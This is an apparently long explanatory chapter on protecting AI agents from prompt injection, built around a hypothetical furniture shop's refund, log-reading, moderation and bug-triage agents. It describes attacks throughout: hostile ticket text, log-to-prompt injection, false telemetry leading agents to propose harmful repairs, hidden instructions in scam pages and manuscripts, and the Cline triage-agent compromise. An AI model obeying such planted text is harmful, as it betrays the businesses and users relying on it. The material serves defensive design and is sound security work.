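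A support agent that reads tickets, sees customer records and issues refunds has all three properties, so it needs supervision under the rule. Meta's own support assistant apparently had all three as well when attackers used it to take over Instagram accounts, six months after Meta published the rule. A check on the email address, which was missing, would have been a "reliable means of validation". Ordinary code can often do this kind of validation, and small refunds are a good place to try it.

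### One refund ticket

Suppose the furniture shop stops giving its agent a refund tool and uses a reader instead. The reader receives one ticket message at a time and has no access to tools or customer records. It may return only an order number, an amount and one of eight categories: damaged item, missing part, wrong item, late delivery, return, cancellation, question or other. Only the first four categories can lead to an automatic refund.

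A logged-in customer writes that the door of a wardrobe arrived cracked and asks for $35 back. The reader returns the order number, "damaged item" and 35. From here on, the shop's refund software does everything:

1. It checks that the order number contains only digits, that the category is one of the eight and that the amount is a positive number.
2. It looks up the order and checks that it belongs to the customer who is logged in. The ticketing system supplies that customer's identity, so the reader can't change it.
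3. It checks that the amount is no more than $50 and no more than the customer paid, and that the shop hasn't already given a refund on the order.
4. It checks that the refund won't take the day's total above $2,000.
5. It refunds the original card and sends a reply that an employee wrote in advance for damaged items.

If a check fails, the ticket goes to an employee.

Now suppose the ticket contains hostile text and the reader obeys it completely:

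| What the reader returns | What the software does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's order number | Finds that the order belongs to someone else | No automatic refund |
| An amount of $5,000 | Finds that it exceeds $50 | No automatic refund |
| A sentence instead of a category | Finds that it isn't one of the eight | No automatic refund |
| "Question" for a cracked door | Accepts it | The customer gets the wrong reply |
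| "Damaged item" and $50 for a sound wardrobe | Accepts it | The shop loses $50 |

An attacker makes money only in the last row, and a customer could get the same $50 without prompt injection by lying about the door. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make a similar point about a program that looks for invoices. An attacker can write a file that tricks the program into counting it as an invoice, but could get the same result by sending an invoice. When the reader's answer is this restricted, prompt injection lets an attacker do almost nothing beyond ordinary fraud, which shops already know how to limit.

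The form is too small to hold an instruction. A choice of eight categories carries three bits. An amount of up to $50, in cents, has 5,000 possible values and carries about 12.3 bits. The software accepts only the customer's own order numbers, so if the customer has four orders, the order number adds two bits. The total is about 17 bits, or roughly two characters of text. No language model reads these values, so they couldn't influence one anyway.

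An innocent customer who forwards a hostile email to the shop could still be harmed. The text might change the category and leave the customer without a refund, or trigger a refund the customer never requested. But it can't affect anyone else's order.

#### The largest daily loss

The shop can lose at most $2,000 a day through automatic refunds, or 40 refunds of $50, even if the reader follows the instructions in every hostile ticket and the shop never detects one. To reach that limit, attackers would need 40 qualifying orders a day, each worth at least $50 and not yet refunded. Refunds go back to the original card, so attackers would only recover up to $50 of what they paid for each furniture order.

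The cap only limits the loss per day, so if nobody looked at the refunds for a 30-day month, the loss could reach $60,000. The shop should therefore count how often each customer claims damage, as well as watch the daily total.

The software also has to reserve each amount before it pays. Suppose the day's refunds have reached $1,950 and two requests for $50 arrive at the same moment. If the software checks both against the same total, it will approve both and bring the day's refunds to $2,050. Running the check and the update as a single database operation prevents this.

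The software can stop some false claims altogether. It can check a claim of late delivery by comparing the promised date with the courier's record, without relying on the customer's account. It has no such record for a cracked door. A photograph would help an employee, but it also comes from the customer, and if a model examines it, the shop has added another input that an attacker can control.

### What the shop gives up

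Many honest tickets won't fit the form. One customer asks for money back on two orders, another would accept either a refund or a new door, and another wants $80. Suppose 1,500 of the shop's 10,000 monthly tickets ask for refunds and one in five of those doesn't fit. Employees would have to handle 300 tickets a month, or 25 hours of work at five minutes each. A general agent might have handled most of them. The shop could add a ninth category or a second order number to the form, but each addition needs its own checks.

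The prepared replies are less helpful too. If the customer with the cracked door also asks whether a new one will match the old finish, the reply for damaged items won't answer. After the software has settled the refund, the shop could let a model write the answer from the customer's message, public product information and that customer's own order. Hostile text could then influence the wording but not the refund. The software should apply the usual limits on recipients and links. The model could still promise something the shop doesn't offer, and an angry customer could post the promise online.

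Free text causes more trouble when another agent reads it. If the reader also writes a one-line summary for the customer's record, an employee can probably read it safely. But if the delivery agent opens the record the next week and treats the summary as an instruction from a colleague, the hostile text has reached a model with tools. The database text reached the notification agent this way in the demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues. The shop should store the summary as customer text and never put it in another agent's instructions or, most simply, store only the category.

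This design also takes more work to build and run. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, point out that using both a planner and a reader roughly doubles the number of model calls. They estimate that reading ten emails this way could take more than ten seconds, though they based that on GPT-4's speed. They also warn that an organisation with hundreds of tools can end up with hundreds of inconsistent policies written by different teams. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to document the exact format of every tool's results, because the planner can't see the results and needs to know their format in advance.

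The refund system avoids most of these drawbacks because it has no planner. An engineer writes the procedure once, and each ticket needs one call to a reader, which can be a small, cheap model. Writing a fixed procedure is worthwhile here because small refunds are frequent and similar. For a request that comes in twice a year, it would take longer than having an employee answer it.

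## Setting agents to read logs and alerts

Many of the words in a company's logs come from outsiders. They are easier to mistake for the company's own words than a refund request is, because the company's software writes every log line and adds the time and the server name. An agent that reads these logs may be able to restart servers or install software.

### How outsiders write in a company's logs

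When someone fails to log in to the furniture shop's website, the server records the username they tried. When a browser requests a page that doesn't exist, the server records the address and the browser's description of itself. If a program receives a value it can't handle, its error message often quotes the value. Engineers want these details because they help explain what went wrong.

An outsider seldom needs an account to get text into a log. GCVE's *Improper Output Neutralization for Logs* describes a flaw, published in 2020, in some applications built with a code generator called generator-jhipster-kotlin. These applications logged the email address submitted in each invalid password-reset attempt, and anyone could make such an attempt.

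Security logs contain even more hostile text, since their purpose is to record attacks. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that a request used in an attack can also contain a message to whatever model later reads about it.

### Forged lines and control characters

The oldest form of log injection misleads people. MITRE's *CWE-117*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, has covered it since 2006. Programs usually put each log entry on its own line, so if a program copies a submitted value that contains a line break, the text after the break looks like a separate entry. In MITRE's example, a program expects a number but logs any other input unchanged, so a visitor can add a false record of a user logging out. Forged entries can hide an intruder's tracks, distort statistics or make someone else look guilty. The usual remedies are to accept only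 values in the expected format and to encode line breaks so that they don't start a new entry.

Text in a log can also affect the computer of the person reading it. Administrators often read logs in a terminal, a text window that treats certain sequences of characters as commands to change a colour or move the cursor. Digital Defense's *Terminal Emulator Security Issues* (2003), by H D Moore, showed that some terminals also accepted far riskier commands, including one that wrote files. An outsider who got such a sequence into a log could tamper with the administrator's computer when the administrator viewed the log.

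Moore wrote that there was "nothing new" in this, because people had known about hostile terminal input for more than ten years. Nearly every network service that used the standard Unix logging system passed on outsiders' data without filtering it, and only some logging programs then removed the dangerous characters. The Apache web server tried to clean its access log but let the characters into its error log.

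Moore thought the terminal should guard against attacks, with its risky features off by default, because nobody could make sure every tool filtered its output. The terminals that resisted the main attacks mostly had fewer features to abuse.

About two decades later, G-Research's *The Terminal Escapes* described similar faults in Python's built-in web server and in kubectl, a tool for managing groups of servers. Through the kubectl fault, an attacker could potentially attack the servers' administrator even without access to the interface that controls the servers. Others had already reported this fault, but nobody had fixed it until the researcher did. InfoconDB's summary of the DEF CON 31 talk *Terminally Owned* mentions flaws on nearly all platforms that could let an attacker run code.

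### Log4Shell

Those attacks needed someone to open the log, but attacks using Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used logging library Log4j, did their damage while the library was recording the text.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that the US government set up to study major incidents, traced the Log4j flaw to July 2013 in its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). That month, the volunteers who maintain the logging library accepted a feature that let it look up data in outside directories. If a logged value contained a certain kind of reference, Log4j followed it and could load and run code from an attacker's server. Anyone who could get text into the log could therefore take over the machine that wrote the log.

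An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw on November 24, 2021. It became public on December 9, and a fix followed the next day. US government analysts gave it a severity score of 10.0 out of 10, because an attack was simple and required no account and no action by the victim. Hundreds of millions of devices were potentially vulnerable. Five days after the disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second.

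Companies struggled to find out where they used Log4j, because developers had built it into thousands of other packages and nobody had a full list. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 staff hours on its response, about as much as 16 people work in a year. Researchers soon found other flaws, and the maintainers issued three more releases before the end of December.

The board found that attackers had exploited Log4Shell less than many experts predicted, though it had no authoritative source for this and many organisations didn't collect the information. It called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

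Engineers could at least repair each of these readers, for instance by restricting Log4j's lookups. They have no such repair for a language model.

### A summary with a link in it

Gemini Cloud Assist, an AI assistant for customers of Google's cloud service, can summarise their logs. In December 2024, Tenable found that hostile text in a log entry could influence the summary (*Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, 2025). An outsider could get the text into the log through an ordinary web request, for example in the field that identifies the browser. For the attack to work, the customer only had to ask a question that made Gemini read the logs, such as which program had run most recently.

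The assistant could then show the customer a convincing link to a phishing page. Tenable also thought an attacker might be able to misuse the assistant's connections to other services. The customer would see the hostile text only if they opened a panel of additional details.

Google said it had fixed the problem on March 5, 2025, 11 weeks after the report. Log summaries no longer display clickable links. Like the plain-text console for support staff, this blocks attacks that rely on such links, but a summary can still be wrong. Tenable rated the flaw "medium" and later included it in *The Trifecta*, which calls this kind of attack "log-to-prompt injection".

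Wrong summaries are a serious problem in themselves. Pandey and Bhujang tested a model that read security logs but had no tools. They generated artificial entries, added hostile text to the 120 malicious ones in each test, and asked the model to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. They tried four types of hostile text. The table gives the success rate of whichever type worked best:

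| Task | No defence | Fields marked as untrusted | Marked, with suspicious phrases removed | Marked, with answers limited to fixed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label the entry | 68% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Summarise it | 96% | 75% | 35% | 38% |
| Recommend a response | 39% | 37% | 21% | 20% |

The average success rate across all four attack types fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with fixed options. This average understates the risk because it includes one type that never worked and another that rarely did, and an attacker would use the ones that work.

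The successful summaries usually left the attack out or played it down and seldom called it harmless outright, so a program that checked only for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of them. Fixed options are less useful here than for refunds, because this test had no way to check whether "harmless" was true.

The model was gpt-4o-mini, which is small and old by now, so the rates are a poor guide to current models. The difference between tasks is more useful, and it means a company that wants help with security logs should be more cautious about a free-form summary than about a label.

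### When the log contains a lie

An outsider can get an agent to do what they want without giving it any instructions, by getting it to accept false information. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, first released in 2025) tested this on agents for "AIOps", the use of AI to diagnose and repair computer systems. These agents read telemetry, which includes logs, measurements such as error counts, and traces that follow a request from one program to another.

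The team ran three test applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service. Requests from outside caused enough errors to set off the alert that started the agent. The resulting telemetry contained a false explanation of the errors and a harmful "repair". Depending on the test, the repair was to install software from a hostile source, return to a version with known security flaws, or weaken a security setting.

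Pasquini and colleagues tested two kinds of agent, each with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, in 180 trials. The agents proposed the attacker's harmful repair in 90% of trials, which counted as a successful attack whether or not anything carried out the repair. The success rate was 97% on the social network, 92% on the shop and 82% on the hotel service. Attacks succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 96% against the older GPT-4o. Another model judged the results, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 results they checked by hand.

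The hotel service was harder to attack because outsiders could get only web addresses into its telemetry, and the standard encoding of those addresses garbled the false explanation.

In a comparison on the social network, the team replaced the false explanation with ten well-known types of prompt injection, and none worked. The agent recognised the text as malicious about half the time and usually ignored it otherwise. Two commercial-grade detectors, from Microsoft and Meta, missed every piece of false telemetry, and a third detector caught 15%.

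Training against prompt injection addresses a different weakness. A model could treat every word in the log as data, as its developers intended, and still be misled by false entries into concluding that it should downgrade the database.

The agents also made the lies more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the exact version of the server software and included it in its diagnosis, although the attacker had not supplied it. An engineer reviewing the diagnosis would see a true detail that an outsider seemed unlikely to know.

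Both models are old. Newer ones may notice more often that a recommended repair doesn't belong in an error message, but a demonstration in August 2026 suggests that companies shouldn't count on it. *The firewall blocked the attack* (Churchill, 2026) describes how the security company Tenet had an operations agent read a web request that a firewall had correctly blocked and copied into its log. The agent followed the instructions in the request and changed domain records, which sent web and email traffic elsewhere. One leading coding agent did this in nine of ten attempts.

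Tenet counted 48 organisations with the same exposed setup, six of them in the Fortune 500. Churchill calls this "a live pattern", but the count doesn't show that any of these organisations has been attacked. The demonstration does show that blocking a hostile request isn't enough if an agent later reads a copy of it.

### How this differs from a ticket

A support agent can be restricted to one customer's records, which limits what an attacker can reach through a hostile ticket. This is the best safeguard for agents that read tickets, but it doesn't suit agents that read logs, which usually need to see the whole system because the fault they are investigating might be anywhere in it.

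There is also far more to read. Suppose the furniture shop's servers write 2 million log lines a day. Employees will never see most of them, so they are unlikely to notice an odd one. A filter that wrongly flagged one harmless line in 1,000 would produce about 2,000 false alarms a day.

That was the error rate of a filter tested in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026). The filter raised the share of hostile inputs detected from 25% to 94.5%, but the typical time per check rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. At that speed, the shop would need about 327 copies of the test machine to keep up with its logs. Placing a faster model in front cut the typical time to 0.18 seconds, but detection fell to 58%. Such a filter might suit a few hundred alerts a day, but it would still be a poor guard against false telemetry, because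 most of the test inputs came from collections of jailbreaks, which look very different from a plausible error message.

An agent that reads logs is easier to protect than a support agent in one respect. A support agent has to read the customer's message to do its job, but an agent looking for the cause of a crash seldom needs to know what username a stranger typed.

### Marking or dropping outsiders' words

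AIOpsShield, the defence proposed by Pasquini and colleagues, uses this. Before the agent is deployed, a program sends a distinctive word through every entry point it can find, then searches the telemetry for that word, as the furniture shop did with its fields. For each type of telemetry entry that contained the word, a model writes a template marking which part came from outside. When the agent later requests logs, software replaces those parts with labels such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one visitor caused 50 errors.

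The three test applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. With the defence on, none of the original attacks worked. The team advises checking the templates by hand, because a model wrote them and a faulty template could let text through.

Removing the words leaves the agent with less information. In a separate test on 12 tasks, with three runs each, the agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 with it. That is encouraging, but every task involved either a wrong port setting or a missing database user, and neither fault depended on what a customer had typed. If the shop's checkout crashes whenever a surname contains an apostrophe, an agent that sees only "User#12" could miss the cause. The shop could keep a few harmless facts about the hidden value, such as its length and whether it contains punctuation, or have an engineer look at the original.

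The defence also misses any entry point the setup didn't cover, and it can fail on messages with no regular structure. Because it hides only the text outsiders write, an outsider can still cause thousands of errors and perhaps provoke an unnecessary restart.

Marking the fields and leaving the words in place is easier, but much weaker. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, marking alone still let through 75% of the best attacks on summaries. They recommend showing where each value came from and requiring the model to cite the fields behind any conclusion that an entry is harmless. The citation lets an employee see when the only evidence for that conclusion is a sentence in the text a browser sends to identify itself.

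Dropping outsiders' words can also protect private data. Koutidis and colleagues note that logs often contain passwords, internal addresses and personal details, which a company may not want to send to a model on someone else's servers. Replacing an email address with a label keeps both the outsider's text and the personal detail out of the model's input.

### A second source that the outsider can't write to

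Suppose the shop's log agent reads that a new version of the payment software is rejecting cards, and it proposes going back to the old one. Without asking the agent, the shop can check its release records for a new version installed that week and have a monitoring program make a test purchase with a dummy card. If nobody installed a new version and the purchase succeeds, the explanation in the log is probably false.

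The second source has to be independent of the outsider as well as of the first log. Two logs that contain text copied from the same hostile request count as one source. A high error count isn't independent either, as tests by Pasquini and colleagues showed. The test purchase is better because the shop starts it and controls everything in it.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests that companies also check telemetry by comparing the events their programs sent with those that arrived, looking for a single source that accounts for most of the failures, and reviewing changes to the rules that define a failure. If 900 of 1,000 checkout errors come from one visitor, most customers can probably still complete their purchases. But an attacker could spread the errors over many addresses, so errors from many sources don't prove that the fault is real.

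If a test purchase runs every five minutes, waiting for the next one could delay a repair by that long, unless the software also runs one whenever the agent proposes a repair. Some faults won't show up in a test purchase, such as one that affects only customers in Norway, and those should go to an engineer.

### A fixed list of repairs

Koutidis and colleagues built a security agent that chooses from six kinds of action, such as blocking a network address or disabling a user, and supplies a detail such as the address. The agent can't write commands itself. Ordinary software checks that the detail has the right form and builds the command from a template.

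In three simulated attacks with 54 alerts in all, the agent proposed 41 actions. In the password-guessing attack, all 36 of its proposals were to block the attacker's address, which was correct. In another, it rightly chose to stop a program but named the wrong target, and the software's check would have rejected the proposal. In the last, it should have disabled a stolen user account but four times proposed blocking an address.

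The system was set to wait for a person's approval, so none of the 41 actions ran. The test supports the design, but it doesn't show how much harm a wrong choice from the list could do. The list includes deleting a file, and even blocking an address can be harmful if the address belongs to a courier. The format check would not catch that mistake.

A list therefore needs checks on consequences too. The shop's might look like this:

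| Repair | What the shop's software checks | Harm if the agent is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the checkout | A test purchase has just failed, and there have been fewer than two restarts this hour | Up to a minute of downtime an hour, at 30 seconds a restart |
| Return to the previous version | The release record shows a change in the past day, and the old version has no known security flaw | Customers lose the newest features for a while |
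| Add a server | The total stays below 20 | A larger hosting bill |
| Block an address for an hour | It doesn't belong to the shop, its courier or its payment company | A visitor can't reach the site for an hour |

The list excludes installing software from a new source, changing security settings and editing domain records. The release system chooses which version to return to, so a log entry can't specify one. These limits would have prevented all the harmful repairs in the tests by Pasquini and colleagues, and the change that Tenet demonstrated, even if the agent believed everything it read.

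The drawback is that many faults need an action that isn't on the list. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that their list favours containing an attack over repairing the damage, and that installing a fix would need a longer list or a person's approval. If the shop has 40 incidents a month and the list covers 25, engineers have to repair the other 15. At an hour each, that takes 15 hours, some of them at night. The agent can still gather evidence for the engineers, but they should look at the release record and the test purchase before they read its diagnosis.

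### Keeping the originals

AIOpsShield changes only the copy of the log that the agent receives, so people can still read the original to find out who sent a hostile request and what it contained. The shop should store the originals where the agent can't edit or delete them, because a hijacked agent could otherwise remove the evidence. As with suspicious tickets, engineers should open the originals in a viewer that displays text safely.

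The shop also needs a record of what the agent read, as it does for tickets. Copying all the log text would be expensive, so *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends storing identifiers, labels and hashes that point to the originals. A hash is a short value computed from a piece of text, and it changes if the text does. The shop should keep the hashes in a separate store, because someone who can rewrite both the log and its hashes can make them match. The pointers are useful only while the originals exist, so the shop has to keep the originals as long as it keeps the pointers.

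The same review describes a system that splits a diagnosis into four stages and records each one, so that engineers can find the stage that went wrong, correct it, and rerun the diagnosis from there. The shop's engineers could use such a record to investigate a strange repair proposed by the agent. They could remove a suspicious log line, rerun the diagnosis several times in a test system, and see whether the agent still proposed the same repair.

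## Setting agents to judge submissions: moderation, advertisements and bug reports

An agent that decides whether to publish a product review must read all of it, including any words meant to sway the verdict. The furniture shop therefore can't hide outsiders' words from this agent the way it can from one that reads logs.

The attacker also needs less than a data thief does. To get a scam advertisement approved, the attacker needs only one wrong answer from the agent, and the company then publishes the advertisement itself.

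### A scam page written for an AI reviewer

In December 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a web page that sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page also had instructions, hidden from visitors, for any AI system checking the advertisement to approve it. In its fuller 2026 account, Unit 42 says that, to its knowledge, nobody had previously reported a real attempt of this kind.

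The page contained 24 attempts to plant the instruction, with the methods labelled in its code, which suggests the scammer was working through a list. The page is good evidence that scammers expect AI reviewers, but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such a page fooled an advertisement checker in real use.

Unit 42 also sorted the planted instructions it found across the web by purpose. Attempts to get past moderation made up 9.5% of the total according to its text, but 5.5% according to its chart. Both figures are lower than the 28.6% for instructions to produce irrelevant output.

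Software can detect hidden text by comparing the page's full text with what a visitor would see, and send pages with large differences to an employee for review. It shouldn't reject these pages automatically, because legitimate pages also hide text, for example in menus. The check also misses instructions in plain view, which made up 37.8% of the delivery methods that Unit 42 recorded. In two of Unit 42's examples, the visible instructions were at the bottom of the page, where few people look.

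### Authors who wrote to the reviewer

Some researchers had already tried this in peer review, where journals and conferences ask other researchers to assess papers and some of those reviewers paste the paper into a chatbot. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), an audit in July 2025 found 18 papers, posted online before publication, that contained hidden instructions to an AI reviewer, often in white or microscopic text. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) groups these instructions by type. Ten were requests only for a positive review, three were requests for a recommendation to accept the paper, and the rest combined requests or specified what the review should praise.

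Crude instructions didn't always work. *Publish to Perish* (2025) reports a test of one hidden in two rejected papers. GPT-4o could find the hidden text when asked about it, but the text didn't change its review. More carefully worded instructions worked better. *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on AI-written peer reviews, describes an experiment with 26 rejected papers and four commercial models in which hidden text reliably changed the tone of reviews.

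Authors can also raise their scores from AI reviewers without hiding anything. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* cites a study in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised the scores by an average of 0.45 points. A search for hidden instructions would not flag those papers.

The 18 papers had named authors who were risking their reputations. Scammers have less reason to hold back because they can quickly open a new advertising account.

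### How accurate model moderators are

When nobody is trying to manipulate them, language models moderate about as consistently as people. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on posts from the social network Bluesky, comparing their answers with Bluesky's moderation decisions and with labels from two of the researchers. The models caught 72% to 98% of posts that broke a rule and passed 91% to 100% of the others. On rudeness, the models agreed with Bluesky's decisions 84% to 91% of the time, and the human moderators agreed with each other 83% to 92%.

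Even a small error rate creates a lot of work, because most posts are harmless. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that AI detectors flagged hateful tweets along with many false positives, so moderation was limited by how many people a platform had to check the flagged tweets. In its simulation, roughly 1,000 moderators could greatly reduce exposure to hateful tweets in German, while at least ten times as many were needed for Arabic.

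Fewer experiments have tested moderators against planted instructions. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on posts that often broke several rules at once, and tried injected text on one of them, DeepSeek-v3.1. Simple instructions had little effect, but a more elaborate kind lowered the model's score from 0.57 to 0.42. The score runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed violations and false alarms, with rare violations weighted as heavily as common ones.

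People can also reword a banned message until it gets through. In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) reworded harmful Chinese posts over 12 rounds and tested them on seven leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On average, 80.3% of the posts got through with their harmful meaning still recognisable. Each rejection helped the attacker choose the next wording, so a company should limit resubmissions. For example, it could send an account's next post to an employee after three rejections in a day.

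#### Verdicts that change under pressure

Moderation often includes a second look, which gives outsiders another chance to influence the model. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, had models label posts as hateful or normal. They then showed each model a false comment from a supposed human reviewer, who always argued for the wrong answer, and asked the model to judge again. The results on one of their two collections of posts were:

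| Model | Accuracy at first | After plain disagreement | After the most damaging false comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 81% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85% | 65% | 44% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 78% | 74% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 52% | 22% |

Three of the four models ended up scoring below the 50% expected from chance. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 began with almost the same score and finished 19 points apart, so a company can't use a model's ordinary accuracy to judge how well it resists pressure. Newer models may do better, but a company would have to test their resistance to pressure specifically.

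It was easier to get most of the models to flag a harmless post than to clear a hateful one. Someone who wants a rival's posts removed could exploit this by filing false reports.

Lu and colleagues also tried to restore the models' original verdicts. Asking the models to judge afresh without relying on the reviewer's comment raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 22% to 44% and Gemma4-E4B's by about two points. A neutral request to reconsider didn't restore the original verdicts either, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell further. The false comment was still in the conversation in all these attempts. A company can leave it out by starting a new conversation that contains only the post and the rules.

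### The bug report that led to a software release

Cline makes an AI coding tool that developers have installed more than five million times. On December 21, 2025, it set up an agent running on Anthropic's Claude to sort and answer issues, the bug reports and requests that people post on its public GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and its title went straight into the agent's instructions. The agent could run commands.

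Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that the agent's GitHub permissions only let it read the code and write to issues. But the agent shared a store of saved files with the job that published a new test version every night, a connection that did not appear in its list of permissions. An attacker who controlled the agent could tamper with those files to reach the credentials that the job used to publish software.

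The security researcher Adnan Khan says in *Clinejection* that he reported the flaw privately to Cline on January 1, 2026, and tried to reach the company again on three later dates. He published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. The company later called its slow response "unacceptable".

By then, someone else had used the flaw. *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise* traces the attack to an issue opened on January 28, 27 days after Khan's first report. According to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), the unknown attacker had found Khan's public test repository while he was still trying to get an answer. Khan had tested the flaw only on a copy of Cline's code, as he stresses in a note quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*.

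On February 10, an anonymous person told Khan that they held working Cline credentials, and he passed this on to Cline. Cline replied the next day that it had replaced them all. But it had deleted the wrong one, and the page it used to check its work didn't list the credential that was still active.

On February 17, someone used that credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent that can have broad access to the computer it runs on. Likhith (2026) reports in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that this version was available for about eight hours and had about 4,000 downloads. Nobody has published a count of the computers that ended up with OpenClaw, but Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

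Accounts of the damage differ. Cline says it delivered no malicious code and found no evidence that user data was exposed. Likhith considers OpenClaw a dangerous program to install without consent. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News, rates the impact as low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start its background service. Plate's point about the service is a good reason to think little harm followed, but the attacker could have used the same credential to send those users a program that stole passwords.

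The attack on Cline was real, unlike the demonstrations against Supabase and Atlassian users. No public account proves every step from the January issue to the stolen credential, but Khan found signs of tampering in the nightly job between January 31 and February 3, which is consistent with that sequence.

Cline stopped its release jobs from using the shared files and eventually revoked the right credential. Khan also advises limiting a triage agent to reading files and using the few GitHub functions it needs, and publishing test versions under a separate name with separate credentials. Doing without the shared files adds a few minutes to each release.

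Likhith's company, StepSecurity, flagged the bad version 14 minutes after it appeared. Cline's normal releases came from an automated system that attached proof of where they were built, but this one came from a user account and had no such proof. The safer automated system hadn't prevented the attack because the old credential still worked. Plate advises software publishers to turn off the old method altogether.

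### Keeping the agent to a verdict

Cline's agent needed to sort reports, but it could also run commands on a system connected to software releases. For similar work, the shop could limit its agents as follows:

| Submission | What the agent returns | What hostile text can still cause |
|---|---|---|
| Product review | Publish, reject or ask an employee | A fake review appears, or an honest one doesn't |
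| Advertisement from an outside seller | Publish, reject or ask an employee | Customers see a scam |
| Bug report | One of five categories and one of three levels of urgency | A report waits in the wrong queue |

The agent needs no tools for any of this. Ordinary software checks that the answer is on the list and then publishes the review or files the report. If engineers want an agent to reproduce a bug by running code, they can give it a temporary machine with no credentials, no connection to other systems and no files shared with the release job.

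When an agent must choose its verdict from a fixed list, an attack can only change the verdict. The verdict can still be wrong, and "publish" is the one an attacker wants. A review also can't be checked against an order record the way a refund request can.

A single wrong verdict on an advertisement can also affect many people. The shop could show a new seller's advertisement to no more than 1,000 visitors on its first day, so that complaints have time to arrive before most customers see it. This limit would also slow the start for honest new sellers.

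### Adding another reviewer

Suppose a hostile review fools each of two models 10% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, it would fool both only 1% of the time. But Gray Swan's competition showed that the same text often works on several models, so the true figure is probably between 1% and 10%.

The shop can make the reviewers more independent by giving them different material. One model could read the advertisement's full text while another sees only a picture of the page. A simple program could check only the age of the seller's account and earlier complaints. None of them should see another's verdict, because a reviewer's comment easily changed the models' answers in the tests by Lu and colleagues.

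If any model flags a submission, it goes to an employee. Suppose the shop receives 5,000 honest product reviews a month and each of two models wrongly flags 3% of them. One model would send employees 150 reviews, and two would send up to 300. At two minutes per review, the second model would add up to five hours of work a month.

*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) proposes another way to choose which verdicts people review. A separate model learns to predict from the moderating model's output which verdicts are likely to be wrong. This should help with hard cases, but if the moderating model has followed a planted instruction, its output may show no sign of uncertainty, so employees also need to check some of the verdicts that seem reliable.

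### How many approvals to audit

Suppose the agent approves 5,000 reviews a month and hostile text caused 2% of those approvals, or 100 reviews. An employee who checks one approved review at random has a 98% chance of missing the manipulated ones, so the chance that *n* random checks all miss is 0.98ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at 149 checks (0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.049), so the shop needs 149 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one manipulated approval.

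| Share of approvals caused by hostile text | Audits needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1 hour |
| 2% | 149 | 5 hours |
| 2%, if the employee overlooks one in five | 186 | 6 hours |
| 0.5% | 598 | 20 hours |

The shop should spread the audits over the month. At five audits a day, it would find the first manipulated review after ten days on average, by which time about 33 such reviews would be online. It should then search for similar wording in everything else the agent has approved, because attackers reuse text that works.

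These figures hold only if the employee can recognise manipulation. The audit screen therefore has to show everything the model received, including text invisible on the published page. It should also hide the model's reasons until the employee has decided.

One case is also too few to estimate precisely how common manipulated reviews are. One in 149 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from well under 0.1% to almost 4%.

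Some manipulation, such as rewording an insult until the model approves it, leaves no trace, so an employee who sees the bad approval can't tell it from an ordinary mistake. If the agent wrongly approves 3% of reviews without manipulation, manipulation would raise that to 5%. To have a 95% chance of noticing the increase and only a 5% chance of a false alarm, the shop would need about 1,000 audits, or 34 hours of work. It might reasonably do fewer audits and notice the change later.

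Employees must choose reviews to check at random, because an attacker who knows that they check only new accounts will use an old one. But random checks are a poor way to limit harm, since they are as likely to pick a review that nobody reads as an advertisement on the home page. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* simulated moderators who began with the tweets that ranked highest on predicted hatefulness and early engagement combined. The shop's employees could prioritize in a similar way for most of their time and reserve a few hours for random checks.

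### Appeals and complaints

Appeals can correct wrong rejections but not wrong approvals, because a scammer whose advertisement got through will never appeal. The shop has to learn about wrong approvals from audits and customers' complaints. Complaints can reveal a lot that models miss. Jian and colleagues, for example, built their test from 5,002 real posts that had got past moderation until users reported them.

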